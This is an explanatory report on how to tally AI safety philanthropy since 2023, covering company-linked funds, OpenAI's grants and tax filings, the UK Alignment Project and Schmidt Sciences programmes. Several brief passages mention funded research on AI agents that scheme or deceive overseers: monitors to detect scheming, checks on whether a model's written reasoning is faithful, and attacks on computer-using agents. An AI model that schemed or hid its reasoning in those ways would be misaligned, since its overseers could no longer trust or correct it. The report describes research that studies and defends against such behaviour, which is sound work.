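# Which new funders count as AI safety philanthropy? Company-linked money and new foundations since 2023

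## What a total of AI safety philanthropy adds up, and who gave before 2023

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm as it becomes more capable. AI safety philanthropy is money that donors give to outside organisations or researchers to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, with no product or service owed in return. The main concern is catastrophic risk, the possibility of mass harm because people misuse an AI system (to design a pathogen, for example) or lose control of one. These grants pay for research into how AI models work, tests of what they can do, policy studies, and courses and stipends for people who want to enter the field.

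Donors care about the yearly total because it helps them decide where to give. Coefficient Giving (2025), by far the field's largest funder, compares causes partly by neglectedness, meaning how little philanthropic money a cause already attracts. All else equal, a dollar does more good where others have given less. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), the organisation estimated that philanthropic giving on climate risk was roughly $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety and security received in 2024. That implies a 2024 total of $450–750 million. Other estimates for the same field are much smaller, and most of this section explains why.

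### How a yearly total comes about

To total AI safety philanthropy, someone lists the funders, collects the grants that each has published, keeps those that concern catastrophic risk from AI, and adds them up by year.

Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023), for example, adds up philanthropic spending on AI safety at a time when a handful of private donors supplied nearly all the money. McAleese published it on a forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to direct charity to where it does the most good, and has revised it as new data came in. His chart covers four named funds: Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, and the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. An "Other" category contains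 a few large cryptocurrency donations. For 2023, he estimates that Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund about $4.3 million, for a total of about $80 million.

Each step in the method calls for judgement, including the filter for what counts as AI safety. McAleese counts work on risks from advanced AI, including the risk of human extinction, and leaves out fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs. The Long-Term Future Fund granted $6.67 million in 2023 across several causes, so he estimated that roughly two-thirds concerned AI. A more recent tally, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform for funding projects in public, uses a different filter. Its 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving combines the organisation's dedicated AI fund ($324.3 million) with the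 whole of a fund for global catastrophic risks in general ($85.0 million). Counting only the dedicated fund would make the figure about a fifth lower.

A total can also double count money, once when a donor gives it to a fund and again when the fund grants it. Open Philanthropy, for example, gave the Long-Term Future Fund $3.1 million in 2023. McAleese left such grants out of Open Philanthropy's figures in his chart and counted the money only where the smaller fund spent it. He was less strict outside the chart. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy, and he listed the full $10 million for 2023 under academic research. Adding that figure to Open Philanthropy's own grants risks counting part of it twice. Manifund leaves some repeats in its table, reasoning that they hardly change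 the overall picture. That is reasonable for a total dominated by one funder, but less so for measuring how much new money a small fund has brought in.

Yearly totals depend on whether money is counted when it is given or when it is spent. In 2021 Open Philanthropy granted $11 million to a Berkeley research centre for use over five years, and a chart by date of grant puts all of it in 2021. The same year, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, received a cryptocurrency donation of $665 million. McAleese left it out. The donation was more than eight times the three funds' combined spending in 2023, but most of it could not have reached researchers for years. The institute's listed grants for 2025 total $7.08 million, according to Manifund. It seems better to leave out the donation and count the institute's grants as they go out, at least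 for a figure meant to show what the field had to spend.

Published lists are also incomplete. The Long-Term Future Fund's public database shows 700 grants worth $30.6 million, but the fund's successor says the full record is more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. Coefficient Giving's database omits a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution, which Coefficient announced in July 2026. Manifund tries to fill such gaps with Trace, a database that combines funders' own lists with US tax filings and disclosures by recipients. Trace uses a best guess where a fund does not report its donations, and AI does most of the sorting by cause. Trace is therefore more complete than McAleese's chart but harder to audit.

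These choices partly explain the gap between $80 million for three funds in 2023 and an implied $450–750 million for the whole field in 2024. Growth at the smaller funders explains little of it, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total for all causes rose only from $33 million to $41 million between those years. Coefficient Giving's phrase "safety and security" probably covers more work than McAleese's definition, and Coefficient Giving's estimate presumably includes many more donors. But Coefficient Giving published only the ratio, so outsiders cannot reproduce the calculation.

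### What McAleese did with companies and universities

McAleese also estimated how much AI companies and universities contribute, but left those estimates out of his chart. Companies do not publish their spending on safety staff, so he guessed the size of the safety teams at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller firm, Conjecture. He multiplied each by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover taxes, offices and computing. He based the doubling on the accounts of two non-profits, whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times wages. His central estimate for the four companies was $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million.

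If he had added that to the three funds' $80 million, the 2023 total would have risen by 40%, though outside researchers would have received no more money. The larger sum measures what the world spends on AI safety, which is worth knowing, but not what philanthropists give.

His estimate for universities is much weaker. It ranges from $220,000 to $64 million a year, depending on how much loosely related research is counted, and he settled on about $1 million plus the National Science Foundation's programme. He kept the figure low partly because he believed most of the academic groups he named already relied on grants from Open Philanthropy and similar funders, whose money was in the chart.

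McAleese included two items of $10 million each in the same list of other sources, outside the chart: a fund set up by a group of AI companies and a grant programme run by OpenAI. Both fund outside researchers, as a foundation does, but both take money from the companies whose models those researchers study. They were small enough that including them in the chart would have made little difference.

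### The older donors

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and says it began working on AI safety in 2015. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has run grant rounds since 2019, funded mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Long-Term Future Fund, which the Centre for Effective Altruism started in 2017, specialised in small grants to individuals and new projects. Its median AI safety grant was $25,000, compared with $257,000 for Open Philanthropy.

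Nearly all of the $80 million therefore came from two fortunes. Even the Long-Term Future Fund drew about 40% of its 2022 income from Open Philanthropy. Its managers wound it up in an August 2026 post, *Closing the LTFF*, where they wrote that the field had few other funders when the fund began. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* introduced its replacement, which has a full-time head and a seed grant of about $1 million.

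In 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and took on $29.03 million of the $63.13 million recommended. A tally that still treats the fund as Tallinn's giving would misattribute nearly half of that round.

### Five kinds of payment

Money for AI safety changes hands on quite different terms, and a total means little until one knows which terms it admits.

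A gift supports an organisation or its purpose and lets the recipient decide how to do the work. A small example is the Packard Foundation's 2026 grant of $150,000 to the SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute as core support for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from different countries.

Sponsored research pays for a named project, often on a topic the funder has chosen. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (December 2025) lists a grant to the California Institute of Technology for using AI to detect a class of biological threats. The fund had asked for proposals in biosecurity and a few other areas, so it influenced which question gets studied. Such a grant is still philanthropy so long as the funder has no claim on a product.

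An evaluation fee, which an AI company pays someone to test its models, is a purchase rather than a gift. Elizabeth Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR, a non-profit that measures what advanced models can do, had so far taken no payment from the leading AI companies for running evaluations. METR does earn a small part of its income from a contract to give the European AI Office technical assistance. Although the buyer is a public body, this is also a sale of services and doesn't belong in a total of philanthropy.

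In-kind support is computing time, model access or credits instead of cash. METR, for example, uses what it calls "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units in which companies meter the use of their models). An evaluator may need such access as badly as it needs money, but this support is hard to price in a total. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA committed computing "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, but nobody transferred that sum in cash. Manifund mentions the commitment but sensibly leaves it out of its table, though listing it on a separate line would also be reasonable.

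Internal safety spending is what a company pays its own staff, such as the 5 to 20 people McAleese guessed were working on safety at OpenAI. It is not a grant to outsiders, however useful the work. Under the definition of AI safety philanthropy given above, gifts and sponsored research can count toward the total, but evaluation fees and internal spending cannot.

A donor can still shrink a pledge, spread it over many years or drop it, so a yearly total should count only money that has been paid. The Navigation Fund, Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund concludes that the money seems never to have materialised. METR (2026) reports raising commitments of around $71 million in six months, but a total for that year should include only the part METR has received by the end of the year.

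### Four arrivals since 2023

Four sources of money have since joined the older donors:

- The AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is a pooled fund of more than $10 million, set up in October 2023, which several payers fill and one body distributes.
- Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, gave $10 million to AI safety research in 2025.
- AI companies have begun research grant programmes of their own, such as the $10 million that OpenAI announced in December 2023.
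- The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit whose wealth is its large stake in OpenAI.

These four sources overlap with each other and with the older donors. The Frontier Model Forum's page on the AI Safety Fund lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the funders, along with Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. It is also unsettled which sources belong in the total. Manifund includes the OpenAI Foundation in its main table, with an expected $250 million for 2026, but puts the AI Safety Fund in a list headed "Not included".

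All four funders make outside grants, which is an argument for including their money in the total. Whether to include it also depends on whether the money is independent of the companies whose products the grantees study. A researcher whose salary comes from an AI company, or from a foundation that grows richer when the company's shares rise, may hesitate before publishing bad news about the company's models. Some of the older donors also hold shares in AI companies, so a test of independence cannot sort funders only by the year they began giving.

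## Grants paid for by AI companies: the AI Safety Fund and the laboratories' own programmes

AI companies pay outside researchers mainly by contributing to a pool that another body distributes, or by running their own grant programmes and picking the recipients. Whether this money counts as AI safety philanthropy depends on who pays, who chooses the projects and what the payer gets in return.

### The AI Safety Fund

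Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund on 25 October 2023. They had founded the Frontier Model Forum earlier that year. To join the Forum, a company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop the most capable AI models or deploy them at scale, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025).

The four companies promised over $10 million in initial funding, according to *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), OpenAI's copy of the joint statement. Part of it would come from "philanthropic partners": the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Jaan Tallinn. OpenAI added in a footnote that Packard had not yet formally committed any money. The version on the Forum's own site, *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, has no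 such footnote, so anyone relying on it would have counted Packard's money too early. The companies expected more contributors, but the Forum still put the fund at "over $10 million" in December 2025, so any later contributions were probably small.

The Forum lists the fund's contributors but not how much each gave. A tax return shows that OpenAI's non-profit paid $1 million in 2024. US private foundations must also publish their grants, so the Packard and McGovern contributions should be traceable too. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft don't have to disclose theirs, so those amounts stay private unless the companies or the Forum publish them. If each of those three gave about as much as OpenAI's non-profit, the four companies supplied only about $4 million in total, and foundations and individuals paid for most of the fund. That is a guess, since OpenAI may have paid more in another year or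 through its commercial arm.

The fund's main purpose at launch was to pay for new ways of evaluating AI models and for red teaming, which means deliberately probing a system for harmful abilities or weaknesses. Earlier in 2023 the companies had signed voluntary commitments at the White House, including a pledge to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in their systems, and they regarded the fund as an important part of keeping that pledge. The grants therefore helped the companies keep a public promise and gave them outside research on their products, but they still count as philanthropy because the grantees owe the companies no product or service in return.

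The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran the fund and handed out the money through a charity called Meridian Prime. An advisory committee of independent experts, experienced grantmakers and experts from AI companies was to support its work, so the companies had people close to the decisions from the start, though as advisers.

Meridian Prime described the first grants in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* (April 2024). It had invited the first grantees and planned to open later rounds to competition. It would pay only for research on models already in use. Researchers therefore don't have to negotiate special access, but the fund pays nobody to check a model before its release.

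Meridian Prime did not give the size of that first round. Impala, a database of non-profits, lists the charity's 2024 operating budget as about $1.9 million. If that figure includes grants, the round was smaller.

The Meridian Institute then asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). The call closed in January 2025. In June, before anyone had announced the winners, Meridian said it was closing down, and the Forum took over the fund.

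The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax class for trade associations, although it says it does no lobbying. Its 2024 revenue was $2,001,096, according to Siviq, a database of non-profit tax filings. That is too little to have included the fund's $10 million, which is consistent with Meridian holding the money. Until June 2025 the companies' money reached grantees through a separate non-profit, but the companies' own association now distributes what is left.

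In December 2025 the Forum named 11 grantees, selected from over 100 proposals. They had received more than $5 million in total, an average of about $450,000 each. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, is building monitors that use only what can be observed from outside a model to detect whether an AI agent is scheming. SecureBio is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. Most of the projects clearly concern catastrophic risk, though the connection is less obvious for a University of Toronto study of how sanctions regulate groups of AI agents.

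The Forum wrote of "a rigorous review process" but did not say who carried it out. Meridian was running the fund when the calls for proposals went out, and the Forum was running it by the time of the announcement, so either could have made the final choice. Who made it is the most important missing fact for judging the fund's independence.

The Forum plans to spend the remainder on narrow projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks. If the first round came to less than $2 million, roughly $3 million may be left before running costs. A yearly total would then include up to $2 million from the fund in 2024 and a little over $5 million in 2025, rather than $10 million in 2023.

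### How a company's payment becomes a charity's grant

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and later set up a commercial company under the non-profit's control. In 2024 the non-profit, then called OpenAI Inc, still governed the company, and Sam Altman was chief executive of both. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists 22 grants:

| Purpose | Grants | Amount |
|---|---:|---:|
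| Superalignment research | 14 | $4,927,000 |
| AI Safety Fund, paid to Meridian Prime | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit | 1 | $333,333 |
| Education, farming, economic opportunity and other causes | 6 | $1,350,000 |
| Total | 22 | $7,610,333 |

About $6.3 million, or 82% of the money, went to AI safety, more than the Long-Term Future Fund spent on it in 2023. The largest research grants were $950,000 each to Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley.

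Sources describe OpenAI's $1 million for the AI Safety Fund in different ways. At the fund's launch, OpenAI was listed among the companies, separately from the "philanthropic partners". The tax return, however, records a gift from one charity to another. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, an entry in the news organisation's database of non-profit filings, classes the payer as a charity to which donations are tax-deductible. Meridian Prime then made grants in the AI Safety Fund's name, so a researcher's own accounts might never mention OpenAI. Any money left in June 2025 passed to a trade association.

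OpenAI's non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation in a restructuring before it signed its 2024 return in November 2025, so the return carries the new name. Observer reported the $7.6 million, including the Meridian and Berkeley grants, as the foundation's past giving. Kindora, a commercial grant database, dates both grants to 2025 and cites the form that private foundations use, although the non-profit had filed as a public charity. A tally based on Kindora would put the grants in the wrong year and make them look like early gifts from the restructured foundation.

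This matters for any total that relies on tax forms, as Manifund's Trace partly does. A total that leaves out the AI Safety Fund, as Manifund's main table does, could still include $1 million of the fund's money through OpenAI's non-profit. A total that includes both the fund and the non-profit would count that $1 million twice.

It is less clear that the money ever belonged to the company. The non-profit received only $4,433 in contributions in 2024, plus $686,838 in investment income. It paid for the grants mainly from reserves, and its net assets fell from $21.1 million to $14.0 million. Depending on where those reserves came from, the grants might therefore count as philanthropy under a rule that excludes only money earned by AI companies. They are still company-linked, because the same board governed the company and the non-profit, so a rule that excludes funders who share a board with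 an AI company would exclude them.

### Superalignment Fast Grants

The 14 research grants appear to come from a programme that OpenAI announced in December 2023 in *Superalignment Fast Grants*. The company offered $10 million "in partnership with Eric Schmidt" for research on "superalignment", its name for the problem of keeping AI systems much smarter than people safe and under control. Academic laboratories, non-profits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, half of it a stipend and half for computing and research costs.

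OpenAI ran the applications and promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline. It also set out the questions that most interested it:

- Weak-to-strong generalisation: how a weak supervisor, such as a human, can train a much stronger model.
- Interpretability: what goes on inside a model, and whether that knowledge could be used to build a lie detector for AI.
- Scalable oversight: how AI systems can help people check the work of other AI systems.

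OpenAI presented the grants as part of its own Superalignment project, so it stood to gain from outside progress on problems it was trying to solve. It could also expect to meet people it might later want to hire. But OpenAI's announcement includes no claim to rights over the results, so the grants count as sponsored research.

The amount paid is less certain than the amount announced. The non-profit's 2024 return lists $4,927,000 in grants, just under half of the $10 million, with individual grants ranging from $102,000 to $950,000. The grants to Cornell and the University of Pennsylvania are for exactly $150,000 each, which suggests that OpenAI paid some of the student fellowships through universities. The non-profit reported no grants above $5,000 to individuals or foreign organisations that year. Little of the other $5.1 million can have been paid in 2023, since the programme opened only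 that December. It may have been paid in 2025, or the commercial company may have provided it directly, partly in computing time. OpenAI may also have awarded less than it announced. Until more payments are documented, a total should include $4.9 million for 2024.

OpenAI did not say how much of the money was Schmidt's. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, one of his philanthropic organisations, and that OpenAI was only publicising and administering that part. The commenter gave no source, but the claim is consistent with OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, which shows contributions to the non-profit rising to $5,023,159 from $1,611 the year before. The return lists a single large contributor, with the name and amount withheld. That contributor could have been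 Schmidt, another donor or OpenAI's own commercial arm.

If the donor was Schmidt, his $5.0 million could have covered all $4.9 million of the superalignment grants in 2024. Universities would then have received a philanthropist's gift that looked like a company's grant, the reverse of what happened with the AI Safety Fund. Adding Schmidt's giving to OpenAI's would count the same money twice. The money would still be company-linked, because OpenAI set the topics and took the applications.

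### The Alignment Project

Companies also pay into the Alignment Project, a fund for research on how to make AI systems follow human intentions and remain under human control. The UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the British government, launched the fund in July 2025 and chooses its grants. The first backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, Canada's AI safety institute and two British public research funders.

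OpenAI joined on 19 February 2026 and committed $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, according to Business Today. Microsoft, an Australian government institute and several smaller funders joined in the same round. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the new money at £12 million and the whole pool at £27 million. OpenAI's commitment was therefore about a fifth of the pool and nearly half of the new money.

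The UK AI Security Institute has published only OpenAI's share of the project's £27 million. Its project page names 16 backers, including governments, companies, foundations and venture investors, but gives no amounts. The £27 million cannot all be counted as philanthropy, because some of it is public money and some may not be cash. When the project began, Schmidt Sciences (2025) described a coalition that would offer grants, computing time and venture capital, with up to $20 million in all. OpenAI's $7.5 million can be counted once the company has paid it, and the foundations' shares can be counted if they disclose them. Even then, some money could be counted twice, because Renaissance Philanthropy is one of the backers and also helps to administer OpenAI's grant.

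The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It assessed each for relevance, feasibility, originality, usefulness and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. These applicants refined their plans and budgets with the institute's staff, then submitted full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. Sixty won funding. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million.

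OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would not "influence the existing process" and would only pay for more of the projects that had already passed review. It announced its contribution after experts had reviewed a large pool of proposals, so it had little opportunity to steer the first round. The assurance is harder to extend to later rounds. The institute planned to open the next one in summer 2026, when its staff would know which companies had paid for the first and might pay again.

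OpenAI also has a personal link to the project through Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor who is one of the advisers guiding its research focus. He is an OpenAI director and chairs its Safety and Security Committee, according to the non-profit's 2024 return. But he was already an adviser when the project launched, seven months before OpenAI's contribution, and the institute does not list the advisers among those who select projects. Another adviser, Yoshua Bengio, has a similar link to a non-profit. He founded LawZero, which won one of the 60 grants. Both links should be disclosed, but neither is evidence that anyone improperly influenced a decision.

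OpenAI expects to benefit from the research, though it does not claim any product or right in return for its contribution. It argued that companies are best placed to do work that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can pursue theory and ideas that no company has on its agenda. Some of those ideas may matter if today's methods fail. The funded projects draw on fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science.

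This division of labour also makes the Alignment Project quite different from the AI Safety Fund. A grantee who tests a released model for dangerous abilities may well find something embarrassing to the company that made it, which is much less likely for an economist who studies how to design rules for AI systems in general. The selection process for company money in the Alignment Project is more independent, but the money supports work that puts less pressure on the companies providing it.

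### Credits, fellowships and grants paid directly by companies

Some announced sums mix cash with free use of the company's products. In the 2023 return, OpenAI reported that it had provided over $15 million in grants and API credits to non-profits, other organisations with a social purpose, and research. API credits let recipients' software use a company's models for free. The non-profit's own cash grants that year came to $2,641,712, so more than $12 million must have come from the commercial side. OpenAI did not say how much of that was cash and how much was credits.

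Credits are normally valued at the price a customer would pay, which can be much higher than the company's cost of providing the service. They can also bring the company future business, because a research group that builds its tools around one company's models may later buy access to them. The $15 million can't be counted even on a separate line for in-kind support, because OpenAI did not say how much of it related to safety.

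It can be hard to separate cash from credits even within a single award, such as the Superalignment fellowship. The $75,000 stipend is income for the student. OpenAI described the other $75,000 as "compute and research funding", which could be cash, credits or both. A careful researcher would count the stipend and check how the student received the rest.

Whether a fellowship counts as an outside grant also depends on where the fellow works and who directs the research. A student doing research at a university under an academic supervisor receives an outside grant. If a company brings fellows into its own teams and directs their work, the payment is closer to a salary, whatever the company calls it, and counts as internal safety spending.

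Companies also make cash grants directly, rather than through a charity or a pooled fund. In late 2025 OpenAI's commercial arm offered $2 million for research on AI and mental health, mostly to non-profits, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. The company was then facing lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or caused harmful delusions. The total excludes this money because the research does not concern catastrophic risk.

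Grants paid this way do not appear on the non-profit's tax return. The same gap affects payments by Anthropic and Microsoft to both the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project, and by Google to the AI Safety Fund. A tally based on tax forms will therefore tend to miss money that companies pay directly, but will count OpenAI's older grants as coming from a charity.

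## Schmidt Sciences and the established foundations that joined

Schmidt Sciences backed the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project, but it also runs its own AI safety programme, which is easier to count. Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded the organisation in 2024 to support research in AI, astrophysics, biology, climate and space. Of the four funders that have arrived since 2023, it most resembles the older donors, because it uses a private fortune to fund researchers who work elsewhere.

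### Two rounds of grants

In February 2025 Schmidt Sciences announced $10 million for 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each. It said it wanted practical ways to test large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, so that they are less likely to cause harm, make errors or be misused (*New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research*, 2025). The recipients include Yoshua Bengio at the Mila institute in Quebec and Arvind Narayanan at Princeton, whose books include *AI Snake Oil*.

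The foundation lists the projects by title in *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*. Many concern AI agents, including one on attacking agents that operate a computer and another on how safely agents behave over long periods. Several concern the tests used to evaluate models. Two study contamination, which occurs when a model has already seen a test's questions in training and makes a high score mean little.

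Most of this work is relevant to catastrophic risk at least indirectly, because nobody can manage a dangerous ability that tests miss. A few projects are harder to classify, such as those on privacy, which McAleese's definition excludes, and those on the robustness of agents that write software. Schmidt Sciences doesn't publish an amount for each project, so excluding three of them would mean subtracting an estimate based on the average, about $1.1 million in total.

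The foundation opened a second round in March 2025 on inference-time compute, which means letting a model spend more computation on a problem before it answers. Models that work this way usually write out their reasoning, and several of the 20 funded projects examine whether that text faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer. If it does, people could read it for signs that a model is deceiving them.

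*Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025), a Schmidt Sciences call for proposals, excluded catastrophic risk research unrelated to its theme, such as work on biological weapons. This narrowed the round to one technical subject, but the round was still relevant to severe risks, because checking a model's reasoning is one way to notice that people are losing control of it. It would therefore be a mistake to leave out the whole round when sorting grants by keyword.

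Tallies can easily miss the second round because the foundation gave no total for it. It capped awards at $500,000, so 20 projects could have received at most $10 million. The University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab (2026) reports one award of $300,000, for a study of whether language models reason towards conclusions they favour. If that was typical, the round cost about $6 million and the two rounds together about $16 million. One grant is weak evidence for an average, but $16 million is probably closer to the actual total than the $10 million in the launch announcement.

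### Larger grants in 2026

The programme began as AI Safety Science and is now called the Science of Trustworthy AI, so a search for "safety" in grant titles may no longer find its awards. The subject has moved closer to catastrophic risk, however. In its 2026 call Schmidt Sciences set out three aims:

- Explain and forecast misalignment: why models that have gone through safety training still learn goals that lead them astray in unfamiliar conditions, under pressure or over long interactions.
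- Develop measurements and remedies that carry over from one model to another. A good test would predict how a model behaves in real use, and a good remedy would change what a model learns as well as what it says.
- Find ways to oversee AI systems that are more capable than people, when no person can directly check whether an answer is correct or safe, and address the risks that arise when AI systems interact.

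Applicants could ask for up to $1 million, or for $1 million to $5 million or more, over one to three years. Schmidt Sciences was most interested in ambitious proposals for the larger sums. Two awards of $5 million would equal the whole first round, so the 2026 round may well cost more than the earlier rounds combined. Schmidt Sciences planned to notify applicants in the summer of 2026, but in September its programme page still listed only the 2025 projects, so a total for 2026 should not yet include any money from this call.

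Even a published list of awards would not show how much researchers had received, because Schmidt Sciences pays for large projects in one-year gifts and reviews progress before deciding whether to fund the next year. A three-year award of $3 million might pay out $1 million this year and nothing later if the work goes badly. The foundation also limits indirect costs, the share that a university keeps for buildings and administration, to 10% of an award.

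AI companies have far more money than foundations, but Schmidt Sciences argues that they have weaker incentives to fund basic safety science than to improve their products, especially when the benefits are distant or spread widely. Academics could do the work, but they lack the resources. This argument for foundation funding is plausible for research whose results every company can use, but less so for making a particular model reliable, since customers pay for reliability.

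### A call with five backers

In June 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced up to $10 million for research on what happens when large numbers of AI agents interact. Its partners were Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with support from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. A group of agents may behave in ways that tests of each agent alone would not reveal. *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (Google DeepMind, 2026) sets four priorities: realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, secure systems for identity and reputation, and methods of oversight. Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders expect to announce awards in the autumn.

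According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, Schmidt Sciences manages applications to the call and the backers consider them jointly. The call is not a pooled fund, and an award may come with conditions from "the specific party or parties funding your project". One grant could therefore have several funders of different kinds.

Suppose that Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA each pay $200,000 towards a $600,000 project. The first share is private philanthropy, the second is sponsored research from an AI company, and the third is public money. A total that counts all private outside grants would include $400,000, while one that counts only private money independent of AI companies would include $200,000. If the funders publish only the $600,000 figure, outsiders can't work out the shares. Schmidt Sciences and Google DeepMind could also each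 reasonably list the whole project as one they support, which creates a risk of double counting.

The terms of the call fit the definition of philanthropy well. Applicants must show why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem, and a for-profit company cannot lead a project. Schmidt Sciences usually makes its awards as gifts and doesn't seek ownership of the results.

Google DeepMind has more say here than OpenAI has in the Alignment Project, where OpenAI promised not to influence the selection. Google DeepMind can consider applications, and it wrote one of the three papers that helped to inspire the call. That paper, "Distributional AGI Safety", discusses the possibility that very capable AI will emerge from networks of weaker agents. ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation wrote the other two. Even a grant funded by Schmidt Sciences alone would therefore address questions that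 an AI company helped to choose. This link is still weaker than OpenAI's to the Superalignment grants, so it seems reasonable to treat Schmidt Sciences' share as independent.

### Does a career at Google count as a link?

Eric Schmidt was Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011 and its executive chairman until 2018, then advised it on technology, according to the Schmidt Ocean Institute's *Eric Schmidt*. His foundation could be classed as a company-linked funder because of these ties and because his grantees may study Google's models.

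Whether a funder counts, though, should depend mainly on whether a company can reward or punish it now. Google cannot dismiss Schmidt, who has already left, and if it does not pay for his foundation, it has no budget to cut. A rule against past careers would also exclude far more money than Schmidt's. It would exclude Coefficient Giving, which is funded by Dustin Moskovitz, because he co-founded Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, develops AI models.

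A career can still shape what a donor wants. In 2021 Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that aims to strengthen America's long-term competitiveness in AI, according to the Broad Institute's *Eric E. Schmidt*. Someone with that goal may prefer research that helps companies release AI safely to research that supports slowing down. But every donor has such preferences, and a gift is still philanthropy even though they affect which research gets done.

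Schmidt's present roles are a better test of company links than his past ones. He has chaired the board of SandboxAQ, which develops AI and quantum technology, since 2022, according to his biography on Schmidt Sciences' website. If he also sits on the foundation's board, the two organisations share a director, and a strict rule would call the foundation company-linked. A more sensible rule would cover only companies whose models the grantees study. Schmidt Sciences did not list SandboxAQ among the leading developers of reasoning models in its 2025 call. Schmidt's investments in AI companies matter more, since they could tie his wealth to the models under study.

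There is no sign that an AI company has a seat on the foundation's board or contributes to its income, although only a full list of directors and a tax return could rule it out. The foundation does have several smaller links to OpenAI:

- OpenAI has provided free access to its models for grantees. This is in-kind support and adds nothing to the cash total.
- Zico Kolter, the OpenAI director who advises the Alignment Project, was one of the first 27 grantees through his post at Carnegie Mellon University. In this case the recipient has the link to a company, and the donor's independence is unaffected.
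- An OpenAI employee appears to advise the programme. Granted AI, a commercial grant directory, reproduces a list of the programme's advisers by job title, one of them "Technical Staff at Open AI". The same words stand under the name of Yonadav Shavit, a member of OpenAI's policy staff, on Schmidt Sciences' team pages. He had earlier worked on grants at Schmidt Futures.

The adviser is the most relevant of these, because advisers may influence which proposals win. But advisers are not directors, and the directory also lists an officer of Open Philanthropy and the manager of another AI safety fund among them. Schmidt Sciences could resolve this by disclosing whether its advisers see applications and whether they step aside when a project concerns their employer. On present evidence, its cash grants should be counted as independent philanthropy, subject to the question about Schmidt's investments.

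The foundation also pays for work that makes AI more capable. In November 2025 Schmidt Sciences (2025) announced more than $18 million for 28 researchers through its AI2050 fellowships, nearly twice the first safety round. Some fellows will design safer models, while others will build "AI scientists" or improve AI for biology and medicine. An AI system that can do research by itself may speed up the progress that worries safety researchers.

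A total of AI safety philanthropy requires only a decision about whether each grant counts. The fellowships for safer models could count if the foundation reported their amounts separately, but the $18 million as a whole should be left out. Subtracting a funder's capabilities spending from its safety spending would measure the funder's overall effect, which is much harder to estimate.

### What the established foundations have added

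Large American foundations have announced far more money for AI than Schmidt Sciences has, but little of it is for work on catastrophic risk. The biggest joint effort is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that launched in 2025 and promised $500 million over five years. That averages $100 million a year, more than the $80 million McAleese counted for the main AI safety funds in 2023, so including it would make the field look much larger.

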